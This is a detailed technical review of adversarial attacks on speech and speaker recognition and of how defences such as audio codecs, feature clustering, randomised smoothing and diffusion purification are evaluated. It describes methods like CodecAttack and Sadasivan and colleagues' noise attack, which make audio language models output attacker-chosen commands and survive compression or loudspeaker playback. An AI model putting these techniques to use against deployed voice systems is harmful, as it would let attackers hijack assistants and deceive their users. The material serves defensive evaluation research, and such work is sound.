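In *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested ordinary codecs far more thoroughly. The speaker recogniser they attacked came from the Kaldi toolkit, chose among ten enrolled voices, and was right on 99.8% of clean recordings. Every attack was untargeted. Five of the codecs used a constant number of bits per second, and two varied the number to suit the sound. Those two were versions of MP3 and AAC, another common music format.

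The first attacks tested ignored the codec. The table compares two attacks: one searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer, and the other is a 100-step PGD attack that could change each waveform sample by at most 0.002 of full scale.

| Codec | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, smallest perturbation | Accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAC, variable | 99.8% | 89.7% | 0% |
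| MP3, variable | 99.6% | 87.4% | 0% |
| MP3, constant | 96.4% | 87.6% | 0% |
| AAC, constant | 92.7% | 83.6% | 2.7% |
| AMR | 96.8% | 94.8% | 15.9% |
| Speex | 93.8% | 88.1% | 21.8% |
| Opus | 88.6% | 84.0% | 23.3% |

Testing with only the first attack would have made the defence look strong. The PGD perturbations are louder, with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 31 dB against 53 dB, but loudness explains only part of the gap. A query-based attack called FAKEBOB produced perturbations just as loud as PGD's, and Opus kept 87.5% accuracy against it. FAKEBOB stops as soon as the model gives a wrong answer, so a small disturbance can restore the right one. PGD continues until the model is confidently wrong, and the codec's distortion is then too small to reverse the error. Fragility like that of FAKEBOB's perturbations may also have contributed to the 0% in *ADAGIO*, because Carlini and Wagner's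 attack keeps making its perturbation quieter as long as the model still transcribes the target phrase.

Chen and colleagues next adapted the attacks to the codec using BPDA, replacing the codec with the identity function when computing gradients. Accuracy under the smallest-perturbation attack fell by 70.1 percentage points for variable-rate AAC and 59.8 for variable-rate MP3, while the signal-to-noise ratio dropped by no more than 4.1 dB.

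For the constant-rate codecs, the PGD attack with BPDA did no better than the one that ignored the codec. This is poor evidence of robustness. PGD alone had already reduced accuracy with constant-rate MP3 to zero, so BPDA could not improve on it. For the other codecs, knowing the defence should never make an attacker worse off, and when it brings no gain the usual cause is a misleading gradient. The smallest-perturbation attack, which has no fixed budget, did succeed with BPDA, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 32.7 dB for AAC and 34.7 dB for MP3. Its perturbations were 18 to 20 dB louder than without the codec, but about as faint as the PGD perturbations that Chen and colleagues counted as within budget.

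They traced the failure to the substitute. When they compared each codec's output with its input, the variable-rate codecs were much closer to the identity function than the constant-rate ones. They attributed the difference to the way codecs allocate bits, which leaves the compressed speech misaligned in time with the original. They suggested aligning the two signals first or finding a more accurate substitute, but left both to future work. For the same reason, they left codecs out of their adversarial training experiments.

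An attack without gradients supports this diagnosis. FAKEBOB uses the model's scores to estimate how to change the audio, so it needs no substitute for the codec. When it sent its queries through the codec, accuracy fell from 76.4% to 23.1% for constant-rate AAC and from 71.1% to 54.2% for constant-rate MP3. The variable-rate codecs did better than when the attack ignored them, apparently because the changing bit rate made its estimates unreliable. Testing with only one of the two attacks would have overrated some codecs, since the constant-rate codecs resisted BPDA but weakened under FAKEBOB, AAC and MP3 most of all, while the variable-rate codecs resisted FAKEBOB but did not resist BPDA.

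Chen and colleagues also cite an earlier attack on speech recognition that used BPDA to still work after MP3 compression, though it needed about 15 dB more distortion. An adaptive attack on MP3 can therefore converge. Das and colleagues did not test one because they feared it might not.

### Neural codecs and audio language models

A neural codec replaces hand-designed compression with trained networks. In EnCodec, one network turns each second of the waveform into 75 vectors, called the latent representation. A quantiser replaces each vector with entries from fixed codebooks, and a second network turns the entries back into sound.

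In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) attacked Qwen2-Audio, an audio language model with a Whisper encoder. With white-box access, they computed two or four seconds of noise that made the model output a chosen command. They tested every combination of three commands, two lengths and two loudness limits, and all twelve worked in ten runs out of ten. To keep the noise effective when played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone, they optimised it under random time shifts, extra noise and SpecAugment, which blanks out parts of the spectrogram.

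*Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) reports that this attack failed almost completely once the audio had passed through EnCodec, and that Sadasivan and colleagues called neural codecs "the most effective defense". None of the three random alterations imitates a codec, so noise hardened against them would not necessarily survive one. The result ranks EnCodec above the other defences against this attack, but doesn't show how much accuracy EnCodec would preserve against an attacker who had planned for it.

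Roh and colleagues' method, CodecAttack, perturbs the latent representation that EnCodec's encoder computes from a harmless recording, rather than the waveform itself. The decoder then turns the altered representation into an ordinary sound file. During optimisation, this file passes through Opus, the codec used for many internet calls and voice messages, at a randomly chosen bit rate. The attack combines BPDA with EOT by using the straight-through estimator in the backward pass and averaging over many bit rates across its steps.

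CodecAttack was tested on three open models (Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3) with recordings of bank calls, job interviews and music. An attempt counted as successful if the model's output contained the attacker's sentence word for word. The reported average success rate was 85.5% when the audio was compressed with Opus at moderate bit rates.

At 128,000 bits a second and the main budget, attack success rates were 21% to 29% on interviews in Mandarin. On the other tasks, they ranged from 36% for Audio Flamingo 3 on English interviews to 100% for all three models on one of the music tasks. The headline average appears to exclude the Mandarin recordings, since a plain average over every model and task at that bit rate is about 73% with them and 85% without.

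The perturbations are also loud. On the bank calls the signal-to-noise ratio averaged about 6 dB, so the perturbation had roughly half the amplitude of the speech. A standard intelligibility score stayed at 0.90 out of 1, so listeners could still follow the words, but they would notice the distortion. On one music task the perturbation was on average as strong as the music. CodecAttack therefore doesn't contradict the narrower claim that compression removes *faint* perturbations. Better evidence against that claim comes from Chen and colleagues, whose attacks survived MP3 and AAC at signal-to-noise ratios of around 33 dB or higher, although they only had to make the model identify the wrong speaker, not produce a whole sentence chosen by the attacker.

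### How a waveform-only test would have misjudged Opus

To find out whether the latent representation made the difference, Roh and colleagues built a second attack that perturbed the waveform directly. It had the same number of steps, the same training through Opus and nearly the same signal-to-noise ratio. They compared the two on Qwen2-Audio with 50 bank-call recordings:

| Codec and bit rate | Latent attack succeeds | Waveform attack succeeds |
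|---|---|---|
| Opus, 16,000 bits/s | 10% | 2% |
| Opus, 32,000 bits/s | 50% | 16% |
| Opus, 64,000 bits/s | 80% | 24% |
| Opus, 128,000 bits/s | 88% | 26% |
| MP3, 128,000 bits/s | 88% | 24% |
| AAC, 128,000 bits/s | 2% | 0% |

The waveform attack met the usual criteria for an adaptive attack. It had access to the model's weights, ran the real codec in the forward pass, used BPDA in the backward pass and averaged over bit rates. A team that ran only this attack could have reported in good faith that Opus blocks about three in four attacks. But the latent attack succeeded most of the time against the same model and codec, with equally loud perturbations. A thorough search of one perturbation space can therefore miss attacks that are easier to find in another.

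Roh and colleagues attribute the gap to frequency. The latent attack had 88.4% of its energy below 4,000 Hz, where codecs use most of their bits, compared with 70.1% for the waveform attack. Within each frequency band, Opus preserved the two perturbations about equally well. Even random changes to the latent representation stay mostly below 4,000 Hz, because EnCodec's decoder produces little above that.

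The CodecAttack paper concludes that robustness to codecs depends on where the attacker perturbs and not on how the attacker optimises. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because every file CodecAttack produces is itself a waveform, so a waveform attack could in principle produce the same sound. The search may have failed to find it. The waveform attack's success barely changed between 64,000 and 192,000 bits a second, which suggests that something other than compression was limiting it. A figure for the waveform attack without a codec would settle the matter, but the comparison doesn't include one. Another useful control would be a waveform attack confined to frequencies below 4,000 Hz.

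Training through the codec also helped the attack survive compression. On one of the music tasks, a latent attack trained without Opus succeeded every time on uncompressed audio but never at 32,000 bits a second or below. The full version, trained through Opus, succeeded as much as 60% of the time at those rates.

The 2% for AAC is a transfer result, because the attack was not optimised through AAC. Reading it as evidence of robustness to adaptive attacks would repeat the mistake that earlier tests made with MP3. Roh and colleagues suggest that AAC removes the frequencies that EnCodec's decoder favours. That may be right, but the attack still succeeded against Qwen2.5-Omni in 54% to 66% of the bank calls after AAC compression. An attack optimised through AAC might do better against the other two models.

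Roh and colleagues used EnCodec to build their perturbations but tested them only through Opus, MP3 and AAC, not through any neural codec, so their results don't show how well EnCodec works as a purifier. An attack that survives Opus may not survive EnCodec, because CodecAttack skips EnCodec's quantiser, while a defender's copy would apply it and might round the perturbation away. A fair test is feasible because the quantiser is the only part of EnCodec without a useful gradient. A tester can use the straight-through estimator for the quantiser and exact gradients for the encoder and decoder, and perturb both the waveform and the latent representation.

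## Adversarially trained speaker recognition with random feature clustering

Chen and colleagues, whose codec tests appear above, also trained a speaker recogniser adversarially, with and without a random transformation of its features. Randomness makes a defence much harder to test. An earlier paper on speaker recognition used no randomness, and its checks for gradient masking are typical of the field.

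### Hybrid adversarial training and three checks for masking

Pal, Jati and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Defense for Deep Speaker Recognition Using Hybrid Adversarial Training*, trained a convolutional network to distinguish between 251 speakers in LibriSpeech, a collection of read English speech. The network's front end is differentiable, so their attacks altered the waveform directly. They limited the change to each sample to 0.002 of full scale, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 30 dB.

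PGD training normally maximises one loss, the cross-entropy. Pal and colleagues expected more varied perturbations to expose more of the model's blind spots, so their training attack maximised the sum of three losses:

$$L_{\text{adv}} = L_{\text{CE}} + L_{\text{FS}} + L_{\text{M}}$$

All the 40-step attacks are versions of PGD that differ only in the loss. The first loss is cross-entropy. The second, feature scattering, does not use the speaker labels and pushes the network's outputs for a batch of perturbed recordings away from its outputs for the clean batch. The third, a margin loss, pushes the score of the strongest wrong speaker above that of the right one. The table gives each model's accuracy.

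| Training | No attack | One gradient step | 40 steps, cross-entropy | 40 steps, margin loss | 40 steps, feature scattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.55% | 6.03% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Against one gradient step | 97.64% | 57.04% | 9.59% | 12.37% | 77.5% |
| Against PGD | 97.30% | 88.78% | 75.55% | 75.34% | 96.35% |
| Against feature scattering | 96.12% | 82.85% | 53.19% | 32.54% | 96.47% |
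| Hybrid | 97.68% | 90.06% | 78.84% | 78.52% | 96.67% |

The hybrid model kept about three percentage points more accuracy than the PGD-trained model under the two stronger attacks. Pal and colleagues then ran three gradient-masking checks taken from Athalye and colleagues.

*Transferred attacks should do less damage than white-box attacks.* Pal and colleagues computed PGD perturbations on the ordinary network and on the one trained against feature scattering, then tested the hybrid model on them. Its accuracy was 97.58% and 97.06%, respectively, and 78.84% under the white-box attack. But the transferred perturbations lowered accuracy by less than one point, so almost any white-box attack would have done more damage. A separately trained copy of the PGD-trained or hybrid network would probably have been a better surrogate.

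Many gradient steps should do more damage than one. This held for the hybrid model, whose accuracy fell from 90.06% after one step to 78.84% after many. However, a model can also pass this check when a poor loss slows the attack without stopping it. The model trained against feature scattering passed, since its accuracy under the cross-entropy attack fell from 82.85% after one step to 53.19% after 40. Switching to the margin loss, with the same budget and number of steps, reduced it to 32.54%. Testing with only the cross-entropy attack would have overstated the model's robust accuracy by more than 20 points.

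*Accuracy should fall to zero as the budget grows.* The hybrid model's accuracy approached zero when Pal and colleagues raised the budget from the 0.002 used in training to 0.01. This check detects a completely broken attack, but with a large enough budget, even an attack that uses inaccurate gradients will eventually cause a wrong answer. The result is therefore weak evidence that the attack is strong at 0.002.

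The hybrid model scores almost the same under the cross-entropy and margin losses, which is more reassuring than any of the three checks. However, its three-point advantage has been shown only against attacks of this kind, all within one L-infinity budget.

### How FeCo works

Chen and colleagues could not adversarially train the system from their codec tests because it learned without labels, so they used AudioNet, a convolutional network, for their training experiments. They used the same 251 speakers and budget as Pal and colleagues. They combined adversarial training with several transformations, and the most successful was their own Feature Compression (FeCo), which replaces groups of similar feature frames with their averages.

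A recording with *N* frames gives *N* feature vectors *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ. FeCo reduces them to *K* vectors, where *K* is a fixed fraction of *N*, rounded up. The version described here uses a fraction of 0.2 and the k-means clustering algorithm:

1. Pick *K* of the frames at random as starting centres.
2. Assign every frame to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the frames assigned to it.
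4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.
5. Pass the *K* averages to the network in place of the original frames.

FeCo sorts the roughly 100 frames in one second of speech into 20 groups and averages each group. If a perturbation pushes the frames in a group in different directions, the averaging cancels part of it. An attacker who knew the groups could push all the frames in a group the same way, but the groups depend on the random starting centres.

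The network also receives the averages in random order instead of the order in which the person spoke. Losing the time order probably matters little for identifying a voice, but it would be a serious problem for transcribing words. Chen and colleagues also tried a variant of k-means that preserves the time order, though not in the adversarial training experiments.

FeCo is differentiable once the groups are fixed. For example, changing one frame in a group of five changes the group's average by a fifth as much. The attacker can therefore compute an exact gradient for any particular grouping, but the next recognition will use a different grouping.

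Chen and colleagues wrote an attack specifically for FeCo. It repeated each frame of a finished adversarial recording about five times, so that clustering would shrink it back to the original frames. The frames came back nearly intact, but in the wrong order. Averaging the gradient over many random groupings worked better. Without adversarial training, FeCo failed against white-box attacks that used this averaging and against those that aimed for more confident errors.

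### Expectation over transformation

Write *f*ᵣ(*x*) for the output of the whole recogniser when its random choices come out as *r*. An attacker who can't predict *r* should maximise the average loss over all possible choices. Expectation over transformation (EOT) estimates the gradient of that average from *R* independent draws:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x),y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_x L(f_r(x),y)\big]\approx\frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x),y)$$

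The equality lets the attacker differentiate each draw separately and average the results. The approximation is good only if *R* is large enough.

Suppose FeCo reduces three frames to two, and each frame is a single number, with values 0, 2 and 4. If clustering starts from 0 and 2, the groups are {0} and {2, 4}, with averages 0 and 3. If it starts from 2 and 4, the groups are {0, 2} and {4}, with averages 1 and 4. Suppose the network's score is the first average minus the second. Raising the middle frame slightly then lowers the score by half as much in the first case and raises it by half as much in the second. If both starts are equally likely, the average slope is zero, but an attacker who takes one draw gets either −0.5 or +0.5 and moves the frame even though this doesn't change the average score.

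Averaging reduces this noise slowly. If the slope varies between draws with standard deviation *σ*, the average of *R* draws has an error of about *σ*/√*R*, so halving the error takes four times as many draws. PGD makes the problem worse because it uses only the sign of each slope, so a tiny slope with the wrong sign moves the sample a full step in the wrong direction. If a sample's true average slope is a tenth of *σ* and the noise follows a bell curve, one draw gives the right sign 54% of the time, 50 draws 76%, and 275 draws 95%.

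Noise also makes extra steps less useful. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) cites a standard result that, for smooth, convex problems, the error remaining after *T* steps with gradient noise *σ* is at most on the order of 1/*T* + *σ*/√*T*. Taking ten times as many steps reduces this limit tenfold without noise, but only about threefold when noise dominates. The formula is only a guide here because attacking a neural network is not a convex problem.

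### The margin before and after tuning

Chen and colleagues trained AudioNet on 25,652 recordings and tested it on 2,887. The training attack was ten-step PGD. Attacks on the FeCo version used ten draws per step in training and 50 in the main tests. They then tuned the attack on each adversarially trained model, using 1,000 randomly chosen test recordings.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with FeCo |
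|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.06% | 95.67% | 97.81% |
| One gradient step | 19.61% | 75.20% | 95.06% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0% | 58.19% | 93.65% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 0% | 53.83% | 85.50% |
| PGD, tuned (1,000 recordings) | – | 47.0% | 60.62% |

When the attack used 100 steps and 50 draws, FeCo appeared to add almost 32 percentage points of accuracy to adversarial training. After the attack was tuned, the gap was 13.62 points, because plain adversarial training lost about 7 points and the FeCo version lost about 25. Measurements on 1,000 recordings have a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the change of sample can't explain a drop of that size.

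In the untuned results, going from 10 to 100 attack steps lowered the FeCo version's accuracy by 8 points and the plain version's by 4. This was a warning, because the attack on FeCo was still improving faster when it stopped. Yet the FeCo version would have passed checks much like the three that Pal and colleagues used, even though its published robust accuracy was 25 points too high. Two black-box attacks that search by querying the model did less damage than the white-box attack, and 100 steps did more damage than one step. When Chen and colleagues had an attack with no fixed budget aim for more confident errors, its success rate approached 100%, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 15.61 dB.

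Chen and colleagues deserve credit for finding the lower figure themselves and reporting 13.62 rather than 32 in their abstract. They also stress how much computation the attack takes. The tuned attack on plain adversarial training takes 100 steps with one pass through the model each, while the one on FeCo takes 100 steps with 275 passes each, or 27,500 in total. That would be a serious obstacle for an attacker who has to query someone else's server, but a white-box attacker runs the model on their own hardware and only needs more computing time.

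Most of the other transformations helped the adversarially trained model much less. Under the untuned 100-step attack, rounding the samples raised its accuracy from 53.83% to 64.08% and adding random noise raised it to 59.22%, while two kinds of smoothing and a reduced sampling rate lowered it to between 43% and 45%.

The size of FeCo's benefit may also depend on the baseline. Under ten-step PGD with the same budget, Pal and colleagues' PGD-trained network kept 78.22% accuracy, whereas Chen and colleagues' kept 58.19%. Both groups used recordings from the same part of LibriSpeech, but their optimisers and numbers of training rounds differed, among other things. This 20-point difference between two versions of plain adversarial training is larger than FeCo's advantage after tuning and far larger than the hybrid method's. Nobody has shown that FeCo would improve Pal and colleagues' stronger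 baseline.

### What a plateau shows

Chen and colleagues increased each attack setting until accuracy stopped falling:

- *Draws.* They tried 1 to 300 draws per step, and accuracy levelled off at about 275. For adversarial training with added noise, 50 were enough.
- *Steps.* They tried 1 to 200, and accuracy barely changed after 100.
- *Step size.* With 275 draws and 100 steps, they tried sizes from 1/5 to 1/100 of the budget. The attack on FeCo was strongest at 1/20 and the attack on plain adversarial training at 1/40.

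A plateau in the attack's strength as the number of draws increases shows that noise in the gradient estimate no longer limits this attack at these settings. It is also good evidence that the earlier test, with 50 draws, was too weak. The attack may still miss the worst perturbation, because even an exact gradient can lead to a poor local peak.

The plateau in attack performance as steps are added is harder to interpret because Chen and colleagues measured it with the largest step size, 1/5 of the budget. Large steps can make an attack jump back and forth across a peak, so adding more steps doesn't help. The researchers later found that smaller steps work better, but apparently did not retest whether an attack using them needs more than 100 steps.

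With a step size of 1/100 of the budget, 100 steps can move a sample by the full budget only if every step goes in the same direction. With noisy signs, most samples never get that far. The attack may therefore have weakened at the smallest step sizes because it ran out of steps. A fair test would have increased the number of steps as the step size shrank.

Sitawarin and colleagues' results on images show how much an attack can miss even when it uses EOT. Their defence applied a random sequence of transformations, such as blurring and rotation, to several copies of each image and averaged the network's predictions. On Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, a standard EOT attack left 70.79% accuracy. Their own attack left 6.34% with the same budget. It differed in three ways:

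- It averaged the network's raw output scores over the draws and then computed a margin loss, instead of averaging the cross-entropy losses of separate draws.
- It gave more weight to gradients that pass through the network's skip connections, which bypass some of its layers.
- It used several kinds of momentum, which carry part of each gradient over to later steps so that the noise from different steps cancels out.

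Accuracy was 51% under the attack with only the first two changes and 23% with only the momentum. Each change either made the gradients less noisy or helped the search cope with the noise. The full attack's results began to level off only after more than 1,000 steps, whereas Chen and colleagues stopped at 200.

In the untuned test, a margin loss on the FeCo version gave a result (86.11%) close to the one for cross-entropy. The paper's tuning of PGD did not cover momentum or repeated random starts. A tester who re-examines FeCo should begin with momentum, since it made the biggest difference on images and takes almost no effort to add.

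Another reason to expect the 60.62% to fall further is that the FeCo version probably trained on perturbations well short of the worst case. Each training update used ten steps of ten draws, or 100 passes through the model per recording, while the evaluation needed 27,500. Sitawarin and colleagues had the same problem when they combined their random defence with adversarial training. Accuracy on Imagenette rose only from 6.34% to 8.68%, while plain adversarial training reached 37.10%. On CIFAR10 the combination reached 41.30%, still below the 45.30% for plain adversarial training.

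Chen and colleagues instead attribute FeCo's benefit to data augmentation. In their view, the random groupings give the network more varied training examples, so it learns better weights. The higher accuracy on clean speech, 97.81% against 95.67%, fits this explanation. It also fits a weaker training attack, because less demanding adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy less. To help separate the two explanations, an evaluator could fix the random seed, tell the attacker the exact grouping and run ordinary PGD. Much of the advantage should remain if the weights are better, but if it disappears, it came from the attacker's uncertainty about the grouping.

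Chen and colleagues released their evaluation platform, SpeakerGuard, but no one appears to have independently re-tested FeCo. Their 60.62% is an upper bound, and it probably leaves attackers more room to improve than the 47.0% for plain adversarial training.

### Attacks that leave out the randomness

Chen and colleagues criticise an earlier study for a more basic mistake. In *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021) tested defences that process the audio before a recogniser identifies the speaker from among 40 people. One defence added random noise. Another used a vocoder, a network that rebuilds the waveform from its spectrogram and also takes random noise as an input. With both defences, the recogniser averaged 93% accuracy across the attacks, compared with 52% with no defence.

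Joshi and colleagues deliberately tested only attacks that accounted for the defence. These attacks used either BPDA or exact gradients through the whole system, and both methods handle missing gradients but not random ones. Chen and colleagues argue that the tests therefore gave a false sense of robustness, and report that added noise stopped being effective once their own attacks used EOT.

The criticism is sound, but it doesn't show how far the 93% would fall. Joshi and colleagues ran some attacks for 100 steps, and if the defence drew new noise at every step, part of that noise would have averaged out over the attack. Fifty draws were enough for noise in Chen and colleagues' experiments, so repeating the tests with EOT should be computationally feasible. The study did include perturbations transferred from another model, contrary to Chen and colleagues' statement that it had no black-box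 attacks, but it included no attacks that query the defended system.

Randomness also makes query-based attacks difficult. FAKEBOB, which estimates gradients from the model's scores, left the FeCo version with 98.08% accuracy, slightly more than it achieved on clean speech. Because the attack did no damage, this result is poor evidence of robustness. Chen and colleagues had already increased the number of noisy copies used for each gradient estimate from 50 to 300. A tester could also score every candidate several times and average the results. *GenAttack* (2018), a gradient-free attack on image classifiers, does this with 32 queries per candidate when the defence is random.

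Stopping an attack too early causes a similar problem. AutoAttack normally stops attacking an image once the model misclassifies it, but a randomised model may classify the same image correctly on the next run. AutoAttack with EOT left Sitawarin and colleagues' defence at 85.46% accuracy on Imagenette. This made it weaker than the standard EOT attack, although it is one of the most trusted tools for testing models without randomness. An attack on a randomised defence has to continue until the model still misclassifies the input when it is run again with new random values.

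### Kenansville, an attack outside the training

All the adversarial training in these experiments used perturbations that follow a gradient and stay within a small limit per sample. The Kenansville attack instead splits a recording into components with a signal-processing method called singular spectrum analysis, discards some of them and rebuilds the sound from the rest. It uses a binary search to find how little it can discard while still changing the recogniser's decision. It needs no gradients or scores, only the speaker name that the model returns.

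Adversarial training raised AudioNet's accuracy under 100-step PGD from zero to 53.83% but did not improve it against Kenansville. With or without the training, the network correctly classified only one of 2,887 recordings (0.03%) under that attack.

This result does not refute the claim of robustness to changes of up to 0.002 per sample, because Kenansville isn't held to that limit. Kenansville also changes the audio much more than PGD does. On the Kaldi speaker recogniser from the codec tests, its signal-to-noise ratio averaged 8.73 dB, compared with about 31 dB for PGD. The result does show that a model robust to small gradient-based perturbations need not be robust to a cruder kind of distortion.

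The FeCo version kept 39.94% and adversarial training with added noise kept 39.80%, while none of the versions with a non-random transformation kept even 1%. FeCo and added noise process the sound in completely different ways, and the main thing they share is randomness. Chen and colleagues suggest that random decisions mislead Kenansville's search. One chance decision can send a binary search in the wrong direction, and the search never returns to the range it has ruled out. An adapted attack could query the model several times at each setting and follow the majority. Until someone runs that attack, the 40% can't count as robustness to this kind of distortion.

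When Chen and colleagues added Kenansville to the training attacks, robustness to it did not improve either, and accuracy on clean speech dropped significantly. They suggest two causes. First, Kenansville stops at recordings that only just fool the model, which are poor approximations of the worst case that adversarial training needs. Second, its heavy distortion may impair what the network learns about ordinary voices.

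## Randomised smoothing and diffusion purification compared with adversarial training

Adversarial training changes a model's weights, whereas randomised smoothing and diffusion purification rely mainly on random noise, which the system adds to every recording before recognising it. Each defence's developers published adaptive attacks on it, and the diffusion purification team also adversarially trained a model for comparison.

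### Smoothing a classifier

A smoothed classifier runs on many copies of an input, each with fresh noise, and returns the most common answer. If *f* is the original classifier, the smoothed one is

$$g(x)=\arg\max_k\;P\big(f(x+\eta)=k\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

A perturbation much smaller than the noise barely changes the mix of noisy copies, so it can barely change the vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter turned this idea into a guarantee in 2019. If the winning class has probability *p*_A and the runner-up *p*_B, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

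$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can change the answer. The Euclidean length is the square root of the summed squared changes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Suppose *σ* is 0.01 of full scale and the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Then *R* is about 0.013. Spread evenly over the 160,000 samples of a ten-second recording, that allows a change of about one unit per sample on the 16-bit scale.

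### Why the guarantee does not carry over to transcripts

The randomised smoothing theorem requires a model to give the same answer for many noisy copies of an input. Olivier and Raj (2021) found in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* that 100 noisy copies of a sentence typically produced 100 different transcripts, so majority voting did hardly better than transcribing a single noisy copy.

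They recovered part of the guarantee by asking whether the word error rate between the noisy transcript and a fixed sentence *s* is below a threshold *k*. The theorem applies because this question has only two possible answers. If the answer is yes with probability *p* > 0.5, yes remains the more likely answer under every perturbation shorter than *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*).

This guarantee is weaker because the sentence *s* need not be what the speaker said, and the result applies to a single noisy transcript, not the final text that the system assembles from several. Estimating *p* also takes tens of thousands of passes through the recogniser for each sentence. This was too much computation for Olivier and Raj, so their evidence of robustness comes from attacks, as it does in other work.

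Their defence has three parts:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the recording. With *σ* = 0.01, the noise is 10 to 14 dB below the speech in most recordings.
2. Help the recogniser cope with the noise. One version fine-tunes it on noisy speech for one pass through the training data. The other, an off-the-shelf version, needs no retraining and cleans the sound with a speech-enhancement filter.
3. Repeat this 16 times and combine the transcripts with ROVER, a program that aligns them and picks the most common word at each position.

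If three copies are transcribed as "turn a light on", "burn the light on" and "turn the lie on", a vote on whole sentences is tied, but a word-by-word vote gives "turn the light on". With *σ* = 0.02, the noise raised DeepSpeech2's word error rate from 9.7% to 63%. Fine-tuning reduced it to 16%, and voting then reduced it to 12%.

### The distortion at which smoothing broke

Olivier and Raj adapted their attacks by using the straight-through estimator for the enhancement filter and EOT with 16 draws per step for the noise. They ran a 50-step untargeted PGD attack at several signal-to-noise ratios, and Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack. The table gives word error rates on 100 LibriSpeech recordings, and its last column gives the signal-to-noise ratio at which the targeted attack succeeded.

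| Version of DeepSpeech2 | No attack | PGD, 30 dB | PGD, 25 dB | PGD, 20 dB | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 8% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 27 dB |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 71% | 79% | 100% | 16 dB |
| Fine-tuned, *σ* = 0.01 | 9% | 43% | 59% | 81% | 14 dB |
| Fine-tuned, *σ* = 0.02 | 14% | 46% | 60% | 77% | 8 dB |
| Off-the-shelf, *σ* = 0.01 | 20% | 46% | 60% | 70% | 10 dB |
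| Off-the-shelf, *σ* = 0.02 | 36% | 46% | 56% | 71% | 5 dB |

The targeted attack on the fine-tuned version with more noise needed about nine times the perturbation amplitude that worked on the undefended model. For both fine-tuned versions, the perturbation had to be roughly as loud as the noise the defence adds.

Olivier and Raj claim that their strongest defence resists every attack that uses inaudible noise. This is consistent with the results for the targeted attack but not the untargeted one. They regard noise as hard to hear at signal-to-noise ratios above 20 to 25 dB, yet at 30 dB the fine-tuned versions had word error rates above 40% under the untargeted attack.

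The vote improves transcripts of noisy speech, but the protection against attack comes almost entirely from the noise and the fine-tuning. Without the vote, the fine-tuned version with *σ* = 0.01 had a word error rate of 46% at 30 dB and 57% at 25 dB, much the same as with it.

Sixteen draws may also be too few. In one comparison at 25 dB, the ordinary attack produced a word error rate of 54% and the 16-draw attack produced 60%. Olivier and Raj did not report results for more draws, but Chen and colleagues needed about 50 against a speaker recogniser with added noise. An attacker using more draws could probably raise the untargeted error rates in the table.

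Olivier and Raj did not include an adversarially trained recogniser in these tests, so their results can't show which of the two approaches works better. They considered adversarial training too computationally demanding for speech recognition because strong attacks on recognisers take so long to compute.

### How AudioPure cleans a recording

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, did make that comparison, on a much easier task: recognising single spoken digits. Their defence, AudioPure, uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to generate sound by removing noise in many small steps. AudioPure first adds noise to the incoming waveform *x*:

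$$x_n=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_n}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_n}\,z,\qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

It then works back from *x*ₙ to a clean waveform, one step at a time:

$$x_{n-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_n}}\left(x_n-\frac{\beta_n}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_n}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_n,n)\right)+\sqrt{\tilde\beta_n}\,z'$$

Here *β*ₙ sets how much noise step *n* adds, *α*ₙ is 1 − *β*ₙ, and *ᾱ*ₙ is the product of the *α* values up to step *n*. The network *ε*_θ estimates the noise in the current waveform. Each denoising step also adds a little fresh noise *z′*, whose variance *β̃*ₙ comes from the same schedule. The purified waveform then goes through an ordinary mel-spectrogram front end to the classifier, which needs no retraining.

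The diffusion model has 200 steps, but AudioPure uses only three. Under the noise schedule that Wu and colleagues list for a companion model, three steps add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.024 of full scale, about 12 times the attacker's limit of 0.002 per sample. More steps would mask larger perturbations but also erase more of the speech. Under a ten-step PGD attack, accuracy was 89% with three diffusion steps and 67% with ten. When the attacker's limit was eight times larger, accuracy was 53% with three diffusion steps and 69% with five.

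### Computing gradients through a diffusion model

An attacker can easily differentiate through the noising stage because its derivative with respect to the input is the constant √*ᾱ*ₙ. The denoising stage is harder to differentiate through because it runs a large network once per step. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every run, so memory use grows with the number of steps and can exceed what a graphics card holds.

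Wu and colleagues used the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a continuous process and finds the gradient by solving a second equation from the purified output back to the noisy input. It recomputes the intermediate waveforms instead of storing them, so memory use stays roughly constant. When the steps are coarse, the recomputed waveforms may differ slightly from the originals, making the gradient only approximate. Wu and colleagues describe their gradients as full and accurate but do not compare them with ordinary backpropagation. Ordinary backpropagation through three denoising steps should fit in memory, so a tester could run that comparison with little compute.

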